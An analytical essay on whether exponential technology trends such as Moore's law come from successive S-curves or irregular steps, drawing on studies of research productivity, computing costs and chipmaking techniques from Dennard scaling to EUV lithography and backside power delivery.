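The size of a bottleneck doesn't determine the size of the improvement that removes it. Toolmakers set out to build machines that could handle the new steel, and ended up with machines that could do much more. This is good for growth, but it makes the steps uneven, and large drivers produce a straight line only if their gains stay in proportion to the time between them.

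### More research for each doubling

A third way to maintain growth is to spend more on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more research it took to keep several trends going. They started from a simple equation:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, both of which can be observed. For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms by the wages of skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is a doubling every two years. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7% a year, and each doubling took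 about 14% more research than the one before.

Research productivity has fallen in other areas too. Yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on improving them grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the crop. More research does not always keep growth steady. Across the American economy, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed. The economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar result, according to the blog Nintil.

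Critics have questioned what this decline means. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to treating exponential growth as the normal case. Each doubling of chip density is a far larger absolute increase than the last, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. The OECD illustrates the same disagreement with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because that constant gain was a shrinking share of a rising yield, percentage growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year.

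The objection is fair about the word "harder". If every researcher had added the same absolute amount to chip density, 43 years of doubling every two years would have required about three million times as many researchers, and the actual increase was only 18-fold. But a straight line on a log plot requires equal percentage gains, and the chip industry would have fallen below that line without the extra research.

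Another criticism is that the equation treats everything between a laboratory and a finished product as research. An article in Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers do not buy, which would look like a failure to find new ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separated the two steps by following the patents of American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research had risen on average, while firms' growth had declined after controlling for growth in their patents. In an earlier version of the study, according to Asterisk, breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled since 1977. (A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.)

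Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a related conclusion from census data on American manufacturers. In 1977–1991, 10% more research was associated with about 0.1% higher firm productivity. By 2008–2018, the figure was nearly 0.2%. They concluded that research had become more effective for the firm that pays for it, but that rivals' inventions now made the results obsolete sooner. Their lower estimate of the rate of obsolescence rose from about 12% to 32% a year.

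This helps to explain why firms kept increasing their research budgets while the economy got less growth for the money. Firms allocate money and people according to private returns, which can stay high even when much of the work only replaces a competitor's product. But the criticism applies less to Moore's law, because chip density is a direct technical measure. Ando and colleagues accept that a narrow field such as transistor counts can be "fished out" as it approaches physical limits.

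### What sets the slope

The chip figures also show how strongly the slope depends on the growth of research effort. Suppose research productivity falls by $\beta$ per cent whenever density rises by 1%. Growth can then stay constant only if research effort grows at $\beta$ times the rate of density, so

$$g = \frac{n}{\beta}$$

where $g$ is the steady growth rate of density and $n$ is the growth rate of research effort. An 18-fold increase over 43 years is 6.7% a year. Dividing this by the 35% growth in density gives a $\beta$ of about 0.19. In the corn example, where constant research brought constant absolute gains, $\beta$ is 1, so research would have to grow as fast as the yields themselves.

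In this model, if chipmakers had stopped increasing their research effort, the doubling time would have been 3.3 years after one decade and 4.7 years after two. If they had increased it only half as fast, the line would eventually have become straight again, but with a doubling time of four years. The model assumes that difficulty depends only on the density already reached, and a sudden physical barrier would break that assumption.

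A growing market can pay for the extra research. If chipmakers spend a fixed share of sales on research, sales have to grow 6.7% a year faster than researchers' wages. Cheaper and better chips attract more buyers, but demand won't necessarily grow at exactly that rate. Industry roadmaps may also have influenced how much firms spent and when. A different rate of sales growth would have supported a different doubling time.

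Substitution can keep an aggregate growing after one input runs out, but only where other inputs can replace it. Substitution alone does not keep the growth rate constant. For the doubling time of chips to stay near two years, research effort had to grow about as fast as the effort needed for each further doubling.

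## Do the records of past technologies show successive S-curves?

Large drivers arriving at regular intervals and small ones arriving at random can produce equally straight trends, but the detailed records should differ. If large drivers succeeded one another, each technology should slow gradually before the next takes over. If progress came in small random steps, performance should stay flat between jumps at irregular intervals, and a pause should be only weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

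### Five paradigms of computing

The best-known case for succession is Kurzweil's history of computing. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. These machines span five "paradigms", or basic ways of building a computer: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches worked by an electromagnet), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In Kurzweil's account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, and as it nears its limit, pressure grows for research into the next. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the fifth paradigm, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to become the sixth. In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said that there were twenty or more candidates to replace Moore's law and that nobody could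 be sure which would do so.

If this is right, growth should slow within each paradigm but not in the aggregate. Kurzweil went further and predicted that the aggregate would speed up. On the chart of 49 machines, the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. So the line on the log plot is not straight but bends upwards. Kurzweil fitted it with

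$$\log_{10} C = 6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100} - 11,$$

where $C$ is calculations per second per $1,000 and $y$ is the year. The formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023.

This formula is one smooth curve for the whole century, with no separate paradigms in it. Kurzweil derived its general shape by assuming that better computers help people design the next ones and that spending on computers grows exponentially. A good fit would therefore support the acceleration, but we couldn't tell from it whether five S-curves lie underneath.

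The economist William Nordhaus checked the long trend with a larger collection in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, starting with a clerk using pencil and paper. The table compares each period's median device with the previous period's.

| Periods compared | Yearly fall in log cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
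|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 0.01 | 63 years |
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 0.05 | 13 years |
| 1940s to 1950s | 0.39 | 1.8 years |
| 1950s to 1960s | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| 1960s to 1970s | 0.31 | 2.2 years |
| 1970s to 1980s | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| 1980s to 1990s | 0.74 | 0.9 years |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 0.61 | 1.1 years |

Before the 1940s, computing improved by around 3% a year, probably no faster than the economy as a whole. Progress then became much faster, most likely starting around 1944. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time for 1910 to 1950 therefore averages decades of slow progress with a few years of very fast progress. The early data are poor. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and Kurzweil's choice of machines led to a dispute with the researcher Ilkka Tuomi. But even large errors could hardly hide a change from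 a halving time of decades to one of less than two years.

The record supports part of Kurzweil's claim. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum tubes run from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979 and microprocessors from 1971, so each successor was in use before its predecessor disappeared, and costs fell throughout. But the rate of decline varied, and it rose enormously with the arrival of electronics. Costs then fell most slowly in the 1970s and 1980s, as the microprocessor was taking over, and fastest in the 1990s, when it was already two decades old. Comparisons between neighbouring decades are rough, because Nordhaus had to change performance measures over the period, from addition speed to suites of test programs. Relays appear in these data only from 1939 to 1944, which is too short a period to show an S-curve.

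Kurzweil's forecast included a date, so later data can test it. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly once they took new types of chip and cloud computing into account. But the decline slowed from the mid-2010s, about when Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to take over and speed it up. New types of chip kept costs falling, as succession requires, but more slowly than before.

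### Six waves of chip density

Five paradigms give only four transitions to study. Burg and Ausubel looked for shorter waves within the last paradigm. They recorded the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using Fairchild's products for the early years and Intel's processors afterwards.

They chose density because the usual measure, transistors per chip, also rises when chips get bigger. After 1973, density doubled every 33 months and chip area about every 100 months. Since slopes on a log plot add, the transistor count should have doubled about every 25 months, which is what they found. Larger chips accounted for about a quarter of the slope of Moore's law.

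Burg and Ausubel then fitted three models to the density record. The first was a pair of exponentials, with a doubling time of 17 months that changed to 33 months in 1973. The second was a sum of two S-curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, each taking 9.5 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The third was a sum of six S-curves. To compare them they used the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

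$$\text{AICc} = -2\ln L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $L$ is the probability of the data under the fitted model, $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. The exponentials scored −26, the two waves −40 and the six waves −46. A difference of $\Delta$ between two scores corresponds to odds of $e^{\Delta/2}$, so the odds are about 1,100 to 1 for two waves over the exponentials and about 20 to 1 for six waves over two.

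In the six-wave picture, density typically rose about tenfold in around six years and then barely grew for at least three. Burg and Ausubel concluded that transistors were shrinking rapidly for only two-thirds of their history. The fitted waves look like this:

| Midpoint | Rise from 10% to 90% | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Multiple of the previous ceiling | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
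| 1966 | 6.1 years | 18 | – | – |
| 1972 | 5.5 years | 350 | 19 | 1.4 years |
| 1980 | 7.5 years | 2,800 | 8 | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | 5.3 years | 31,000 | 11 | 3.2 years |
| 1999 | 4.9 years | 680,000 | 22 | 1.8 years |
| 2008 | 9.5 years | 8.9 million | 13 | 2.4 years |

The last column divides the years since the previous midpoint by the number of doublings between the two ceilings. (The published value for the last ceiling is $10^{9.95}$, far outside its own confidence interval of $10^{6.9}$ to $10^{7.0}$. The table assumes a misprint for $10^{6.95}$.)

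These waves roughly fit the succession account. Each ceiling is about ten times the previous one, and the midpoints are 6 to 11 years apart. For a perfectly straight line, however, waves with larger gains would have to follow longer gaps. The two largest gains, 19-fold and 22-fold, came after gaps of only six and eight years, and the implied doubling time ranges from 1.4 to 3.2 years. The line looks straight because it spans almost 19 doublings, which makes a deviation of one doubling look small.

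The six-wave model has 18 parameters, three per wave, fitted to at most 55 yearly values. The AICc penalizes extra parameters. With 55 values, the penalty is about 14 for six parameters and 55 for 18, and the six-wave model won despite the larger penalty. However, Burg and Ausubel first ran an algorithm over the data to find fast growth followed by a plateau, and used the result to set the number of waves and the starting values for the fit. The AICc treats the number of waves as if it had been chosen without seeing the data. It also treats the errors around each curve as independent, but the errors around the exponentials came in long runs. Those runs are a good reason to doubt the exponentials, but they also make odds of 1,100 to 1 look too precise.

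I would worry more about the missing competitor, a model of random steps.

If a firm brought out denser processes at random times, averaging one every two years, about 22% of the waits would last longer than three years. Over 54 years, that would give about 27 steps and six long pauses, as many as Burg and Ausubel found. Random pauses would be scattered much less evenly than theirs, which is evidence for real waves. But their algorithm looked for plateaus of a minimum length, so it could not have found waves very close together.

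The record also covers only Fairchild and Intel, so a plateau at Intel may not have been a plateau for the industry if a competitor's chips were improving at the time. Burg and Ausubel acknowledge that building a database of other producers would take a lot of work.

They matched technologies to the waves only after fitting the curves, and for two of the waves they wrote "perhaps". For the fifth, they named a product, Intel's 80486 processor of 1989, which held more transistors but does not explain how Intel put more on a chip. Every decade of chipmaking had several important inventions, so almost any wave would have a candidate close to it in time.

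Burg and Ausubel did not expect the succession to go on forever. They made what they called a "speculative leap" and fitted one more S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves. That curve levelled off after one or two further waves.

### Steps and waits

In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets to see whether individual technologies follow S-curves at all. They found that performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then improved sharply, often more than once, whereas a single S-curve would have levelled off for good. Competing technologies could also overtake each other several times, or never.

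Sood and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model, Step And Wait, and tested it on 25 technologies in lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured for lamps in lumens per watt. The model draws the size of each step and the wait before it from probability distributions. It estimates each technology's typical step and wait partly from that technology's history and partly from the histories of the others.

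For the contest, they hid the last five years of each record and used each model to predict them. The table gives the median error in the natural logarithm of performance. The last column shows the error when the models could also use facts such as a technology's age and its number of competitors.

| Model | Predicted path | Median error | Median error with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Irregular steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
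| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | Straight line on a log plot | 0.45 | 0.30 |

An error of 0.20 means the forecast was off by about 22%, and an error of 0.45 means about 57%. Without the extra information, all three S-curves beat the exponential, which fits the idea that individual technologies slow down. But the forecast that nothing would change came second. Many of these technologies hardly improved over five years, and Step And Wait got several perfect scores by predicting a flat line. It did badly on some fast-moving technologies, with an average error of 1.39, or a factor of four, for LED lamps and laser printers. It had the lowest error, sometimes tied, for 10 of the 25 technologies. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of methods for extrapolating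 trends, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best. One contest with a five-year horizon can't settle which method is best.

Sood and colleagues' data collection also favours steps. They counted products on sale, so years of gradual progress in a laboratory would appear as a plateau followed by a jump on the launch date. They also assumed that performance did not rise between recorded improvements. Their results therefore describe the products available to customers better than the underlying engineering.

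The steps varied greatly in size. In the model, the average step for magnetic storage was 42%, after a wait of 15 months. For incandescent lamps it was 12% after almost 20 years, and for fibre optics it was about ninefold after less than two years. Because of this variation, Moore's law did not generalise. Sood and colleagues used the popular 18-month version, and only fibre optics and wireless came close to it. Against Moore's two-year figure, fibre, wireless and copper cable were faster, and most of the other technologies were much slower.

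Kryder's law, which says that magnetic storage density doubles every 13 months, failed even for magnetic storage, which took an average of 28 months to double. The record for magnetic storage goes back to 1937, however, so the average could hide a period in which the law held.

The slope would stay steady only if larger steps followed longer waits. Sood and colleagues found some sign of this: after they controlled for other factors, technologies with longer average waits in the past took larger steps. Across all 25 technologies, though, the correlation between step size and waiting time was −0.32, so technologies with longer waits tended to take smaller steps. Any compensation was not enough to give different technologies the same growth rate.

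### One straight line from either pattern

The clearest evidence for succession is that new technologies replaced old ones while the aggregate kept rising. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and chip density kept increasing past each apparent plateau. The evidence for irregular steps comes mostly from individual technologies, and also from computing costs, which fell at different rates in different decades.

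A technology that has levelled off on an S-curve is near its ceiling, and further progress needs a successor. In the Step And Wait model, it may only be between steps. Sood and colleagues estimated an average wait of 14 years between improvements in gas-discharge lamps, so a decade without progress was normal for them and not a sign that they had reached a ceiling. A technology that has been overtaken can also regain the lead. In computer monitors, liquid-crystal displays passed the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and passed them for good in 2001.

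A measure that follows the best product available can be smoother than any of the technologies behind it, because it rises whenever one of the leading competitors improves. It is smoother still when performance is the product of many components, just as a total is steadier when it depends on many small random changes rather than a few large ones. Imagine a machine whose performance is the product of ten components, each of which improves in jumps of 41% at random times, five years apart on average. Each component's record would look like an irregular staircase, while the machine's would look roughly like a straight line on a log scale, with a doubling time of one year.

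Regularly spaced S-curves would give the same average slope as irregularly spaced ones, but with smaller departures from a straight line. The dates when engineers put each new technique into production are better evidence of successive S-curves than the straightness of the trend, provided the dates come from engineering records rather than from bends in the curve.

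## What kept Moore's law going after simple shrinking stopped working?

Engineering records include such dates for most of the techniques behind Moore's law. Until the early 2000s, most of the progress came from printing the same kind of transistor smaller. Smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster and used less power, so several trends rose together and "Moore's law" could refer to any of them. Then the trends separated, and chipmakers needed a new invention every few years to keep even one of them going.

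### Dennard scaling

A transistor on a chip is a switch. Voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel of silicon underneath, and a thin insulator separates the two. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink this switch in proportion. Rieger (2019), in *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography*, lists their rules. Engineers divide every length by a factor κ, divide the voltage by κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that make the silicon conduct. The rest follows:

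1. The current $I$ falls by κ.
2. Capacitance $C$, the charge the gate needs for each volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by κ² and the thickness by κ, so capacitance falls by κ.
3. The switching time is $VC/I$, the charge divided by the current. All three quantities fall by κ, so the switching time does too, and the circuit can run κ times as fast.
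4. Power is $VI$, which falls by κ².
5. The same area now holds κ² as many circuits, each using 1/κ² of the power, so power per unit of area stays constant.

When κ is 1.4, roughly the change from one generation of chips to the next, a transistor takes up half the area, runs 40% faster and uses half the power, so a chip with twice as many transistors gets no hotter.

Chipmakers followed these rules closely for only about a decade. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005), the industry kept the voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. This was possible because it had just switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly when it switches, which had cut power about tenfold. Once chips had used up that one-time gain, voltage began to fall in step with transistor size. Designers meanwhile raised clock speeds faster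 than the transistors alone allowed, by doing less work in each clock cycle. Power per unit of area therefore rose about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, despite Dennard's fifth rule.

### Leakage and the clock-speed plateau

A transistor leaks some current even when it is off. The amount depends on its threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which it turns on. When the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or the transistor becomes slow to switch. According to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts in a hot chip raises leakage tenfold. At that rate, dividing a threshold of 0.3 volts by 1.4 would lower it by 86 millivolts and multiply the leakage by about seven.

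Shrinking the transistor does not reduce the 100 millivolts, which reflect the heat energy of electrons and so depend on temperature, not size. Dennard had noted this limit in 1974, according to Horowitz and colleagues. It took effect about thirty years later, when leakage became a significant part of total power at the 90-nanometre generation of chip manufacturing. (Chipmakers name each generation after a length, but the names no longer match any real dimension.) Dennard and colleagues concluded that lowering the voltage further would increase the total power needed for a given speed.

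With the voltage fixed, the arithmetic changes. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to

$$P = C V^2 f,$$

where $f$ is the clock speed. If $C$ falls by κ and $f$ rises by κ, the power per circuit stays the same. But κ² as many circuits fit in the same area, so power density doubles with each generation. Even at a fixed clock speed it rises by 40%.

Chip power density peaked at about 100 watts per square centimetre at the 65-nanometre generation, by Rieger's estimate. The filament of a household light bulb gives off about 70. Chipmakers could not remove much more heat from a chip, so they stopped raising clock speeds, which had grown 1.8-fold every two years in the late 1990s. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz. Its fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, but would have passed 1,000 gigahertz if speeds had kept growing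 at the late-1990s rate.

Transistors were still getting smaller, so designers used more of them to make up for the missing speed. Two processors running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and they use less power because they need less voltage. Dennard and colleagues calculated that two generations of shrinking, with a modest cut in voltage, would let a chip hold four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, for the same total power. Making a single processor more complex was a worse use of the transistors, because doubling its area brings only about 40% more performance, by a rule of thumb from Fred Pollack of Intel. Using more processors in place of faster ones is input substitution, and it works best for tasks that divide into parallel parts.

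### New materials and shapes for the transistor

Transistors also reached physical limits that made them harder to shrink. Three changes between 2003 and 2012 addressed those limits, but none restored Dennard scaling.

Engineers had been increasing the current through each transistor by shortening its gate, but by the early 2000s they could hardly shorten it further. They turned first to strained silicon, a crystal stretched or squeezed so that charge moves through it more easily. From 2003, Intel strained the silicon by placing a compound of silicon and germanium, whose atoms sit further apart, at both ends of the channel. This gave 10–20% more current for about 2% more manufacturing cost.

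The next limit was the insulator under the gate, by then little more than a nanometre thick. Electrons tunnelled through it, and this leakage grows exponentially as the layer gets thinner. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 2006 that insulator scaling had come to an end "unless a high-κ solution succeeds". (This κ measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field and is different from the earlier κ.) Capacitance depends on κ divided by thickness, so a material with five times the κ can be five times as thick and have the same capacitance. Intel introduced a hafnium-based insulator in 2007, along with a metal gate because the old silicon gate worked poorly with it. Leakage through the gate fell more than tenfold.

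Current still leaked through the channel. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel only from above, so when the channel is very short, some current gets past underneath. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped over three sides. This design switches off more completely, which allowed Intel to lower the voltage again in 2012 after years of little change. The transistor also takes up less of the chip's surface because much of the channel's width is vertical.

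These changes mattered mainly because they let transistors keep shrinking without becoming useless. Their direct contribution to density was modest. Rieger estimated that by 2019, they and other ways of packing circuits more tightly, such as placing contacts on top of the gates, had together increased density by a factor of nearly three. In growth accounting terms, these changes were inputs with few substitutes, and each was very valuable when it was in short supply.

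### Printing lines finer than the light allows

Most of the density came from lithography, which prints the circuit with light. The closest spacing of lines that an optical tool can print, from one line to the next, is

$$\text{minimum pitch} = 0.5\,\frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The best tools using deep ultraviolet light had a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of 71 nanometres. Toolmakers dropped plans for a 157-nanometre wavelength when it became clear that it could not beat the existing tools.

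Chipmakers got past the limit with multiple patterning, which spread through the industry from the late 2000s. One version splits the pattern between two or more masks and prints them in turn, so that the lines of one fall between the lines of the other. Another version deposits a thin film on both sides of every printed line and then removes the line, leaving two lines for each original, or four if the process is repeated. University engineers had patterned transistors this way by 2002, using ordinary deposition and etching equipment. Together with methods of sharpening the image, multiple patterning more than quadrupled the number of lines that could fit in a given width. The extra steps also added cost, which Rieger put at about 15% per generation.

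The intended successor was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Lenses absorb such light, so EUV tools use mirrors. The first tools had an NA of 0.33 and a limit of about 20 nanometres. Mack recalled in IEEE Spectrum that the industry had expected EUV as early as 2004, but high-volume production began in 2019.

Lithography provides some of the best evidence for the succession account in the history of chips. Before the 1990s, better optical tools shrank the pitch to about 0.8 times its previous value every two years. In the decade before 2019 the tools barely improved, but image sharpening and multiple patterning kept the average at 0.8, at greater expense. EUV arrived fifteen years after its first target date, with a resolution roughly where the old trend in tools would have put it. The pace was not always the same, however, because in the late 1990s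 the pitch shrank to 0.62 times its previous value every two years until it caught up with what the tools could print.

The next version of EUV, High-NA, raises the NA to 0.55 and lowers the limit to about 12 nanometres. In July, Cutress reported in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026) that Intel was using a $380 million High-NA scanner for some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors. One exposure on it replaces several steps on an ordinary EUV tool. By September, High-NA tools had processed more than a million wafers, including those used for testing and research (Evertiq, *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone*, 2026).

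### Sheets, back-side wires and stacked chips

As FinFETs got shorter, they began to leak at the base of the fin, where there is no gate. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Samsung began producing these transistors in 2022, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC followed in late 2025 with its 2-nanometre process, N2. TSMC says N2 is 10–15% faster than its predecessor, N3E, at the same power, or uses 25–30% less power at the same speed, and is about 15% denser. *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reported that a single plant was making 20,000 N2 wafers a month by July.

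Wiring had become a limit too. Power and signal wires used to compete for space on the front of the chip, and voltage dropped along the power lines as they got thinner. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side of the silicon. Intel introduced it in 2025 with its 18A process, and Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, put 18A's output at up to 15,000 wafers a month. TSMC's version, A16, connects the power wires directly to each transistor from below. Compared with N2P, an improved N2, A16 is 8–10% faster at the same power or uses 15–20% less power at the same speed, and is 8–10% denser, according to 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*. Volume production was due in the last quarter of 2026, and in mid-November Sean (2026), in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*, still described it as a target.

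These density gains are small. If TSMC's figures for successive processes can be multiplied together, density rose by about 25% between N3E in late 2023 and A16 in late 2026. At that rate, it would take about nine years to double. The figures describe a mix of circuits, some of which hardly shrink any more, so the density of logic alone rises faster. TSMC plans its next full generation, A14, for 2028, with about 20% more logic density than N2. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, found A14 progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage.

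A chip also cannot be larger than the area a lithography tool prints in one exposure, about 850 square millimetres, and the largest processors have reached that size. Designers avoid this limit by dividing a processor into chiplets, separate pieces of silicon connected inside one package. Small pieces also waste less silicon, since a defect ruins only the piece it is on. AMD began selling large server processors made this way in 2017, but IBM had put many chips in one module around 1980, and Moore's 1965 article suggested that building large systems from separately packaged parts might be cheaper.

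Chipmakers also stack chips. Since 2022, AMD has sold processors with extra memory bonded on top, using copper pads that join directly without solder. Zvi Or-Bach, head of the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, considers this a first step towards full 3D integration, which would also need new ways to work around defects. Engineers hope to stack the transistors themselves next, placing the two types that every CMOS circuit needs one on top of the other. Intel (2023) has demonstrated this in the laboratory. SemiAnalysis estimates that it would increase density about 1.5-fold, or a little over half a doubling.

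### Decades on the shelf

Most of these techniques were old when they entered production.

| Technique | Early laboratory version | First volume production | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | 1992 | 2003 | 11 |
| High-κ insulator and metal gate | late 1990s | 2007 | about 10 |
| FinFET | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
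| Backside power delivery | about 2019 | 2025 | about 6 |

The six techniques were discovered at irregular intervals, three of them in the late 1980s, but they entered production more evenly, three to seven years apart. Chipmakers evidently adopted a technique when the old method had failed and the new one was good enough to manufacture, and an industry roadmap helped them coordinate this. So if there is a stock of ideas to draw on, drivers need not arrive as randomly as discoveries. Some of the long waits were involuntary, though, since the industry wanted EUV fifteen years before it could use it.

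A list of successes also leaves out the failures. Chipmakers never adopted 157-nanometre lithography, or the 450-millimetre wafers that should have lowered the cost of every chip. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues examined transistors with a second gate underneath, and chips that run at low temperature. They found the alternative structures then under study hard to build and only incrementally better. Chipmakers adopted FinFETs for mainstream processors instead. Having several candidates made it more likely that one would work in time.

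### Six measures that used to move together

Rieger's analysis of microprocessors gives growth factors for two periods, 1995–2000 and 2010–2017. The table shows these as doubling and halving times, along with some later figures.

| Measure | 1995–2000 | 2010–2017 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | doubled in about 2 years | about 2 years | 21 billion in 2017, 208 billion in 2024 |
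| Logic density | doubled in 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 8–10% more from N2P to A16 |
| Clock speed | doubled in 2.4 years | fell slightly | 3.8 GHz in 2004, 6.2 GHz in 2024 |
| Energy per switching event | halved in 1.1 years | 4.2 years | 15–20% less power from N2P to A16 |
| Cost per transistor | halved in 1.7 years | 3.9 years | 4% less at 3 nm than at 5 nm |
| Area of a memory cell | halved in about 3.2 years | about 3.2 years | 0.021 µm² in both 2020 and 2025 |

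The transistor count has the best record. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. But the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, while Nvidia's V100, from 2017, had 21.1 billion transistors on a single piece. Between the two, the count per package doubled every 2.1 years and the count per piece of silicon every 3.0 years. The trend stayed straight partly because "chip" came to mean a package that can hold more than one piece of silicon. The industry's next goal is a trillion transistors, according to 3D InCites' *Trillion Transistors at IEDM* (2024). At the recent pace, the count per package would reach that around 2029.

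The count had been steadier than density even before this. By Rieger's figures, density doubled about every three years until the mid-1990s, every year and a half until the early 2000s, and nearly every two years after that. In the slow period, chipmakers made their chips bigger. In the fast period, Mack noted, most designers did not use all the transistors that they could have afforded. How many transistors a chip has is partly a choice, and choices can smooth a trend. (The density record itself is disputed. Burg and Ausubel found that miniaturisation at Intel slowed substantially after 2000.)

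Energy per switching event fell about 2,000-fold between 1990 and 2019. Smaller dimensions contributed a factor of about 50, and lower voltage contributed slightly more than 25. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so the drop from 5 volts to just under 1 volt accounts for almost all of the second factor. Chipmakers can hardly make another fivefold cut, because a transistor cannot run on 0.2 volts without a much lower threshold voltage.

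Memory cells stopped shrinking. Fast on-chip memory uses six transistors for each bit, and engineers had already packed them as tightly as they could. When lithography slowed, memory could not gain from cleverer packing as logic could. Moore's "cleverness" had reached a similar limit in the memory chips of 1975. The memory cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in both TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2020 and Intel's 18A five years later. If memory fills half of a chip, halving the area of everything else makes the chip only a quarter smaller. This is one reason to put memory on a separate piece of silicon and stack it.

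### The cost of a transistor

Sources disagree most about cost. For decades, chipmakers kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon roughly constant, so the cost per transistor fell as fast as density rose. Lithography tools became 100 times as expensive over 35 years, but also 100 times as fast. Mack found that by 2015 the cost per area had been rising by about 10% a year for a decade while the area per transistor fell by 25% a year, so each transistor still got about 17% cheaper every year. Mack suspected that the cost per transistor would stop falling in 2015.

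Milind Shah of Google told a conference in 2023 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling even earlier, at the 28-nanometre generation, and had been flat since. Or-Bach, who reported Shah's analysis, had predicted this in 2014 and sells an alternative to shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that the cost of 100 million gates has risen since 28-nanometre production began in 2012.

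*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives a different path for the cost per transistor. With the cost at 12 nanometres set to 1.00, its estimates are 0.62 at 7 nanometres, 0.52 at 5 and 0.50 at 3. On these figures, transistors got much cheaper after 28 nanometres, and the decline ended only recently. Even that recent end is uncertain, because multiplying the article's wafer prices by its transistor areas gives a fall of about 21% between 5 and 3 nanometres, instead of 4%. The old rate of decline has ended on either account, but it is unclear whether this happened around 2012 or around 2020.

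In 1965, Moore's law described the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. If a newer process no longer makes transistors cheaper, there is little reason for that number to grow. Or-Bach argues that the largest chips keep growing because putting more on one chip improves the performance of the whole system, which customers will pay for.

### One trend or several

Rieger calculated performance per watt per dollar for each circuit. It improved 7- to 10-fold every two years in 1995–2000 and 2.4- to 4.7-fold in 2010–2017, with design accounting for more of the improvement in the later period. These figures are for general-purpose processors, and specialised chips have probably improved faster.

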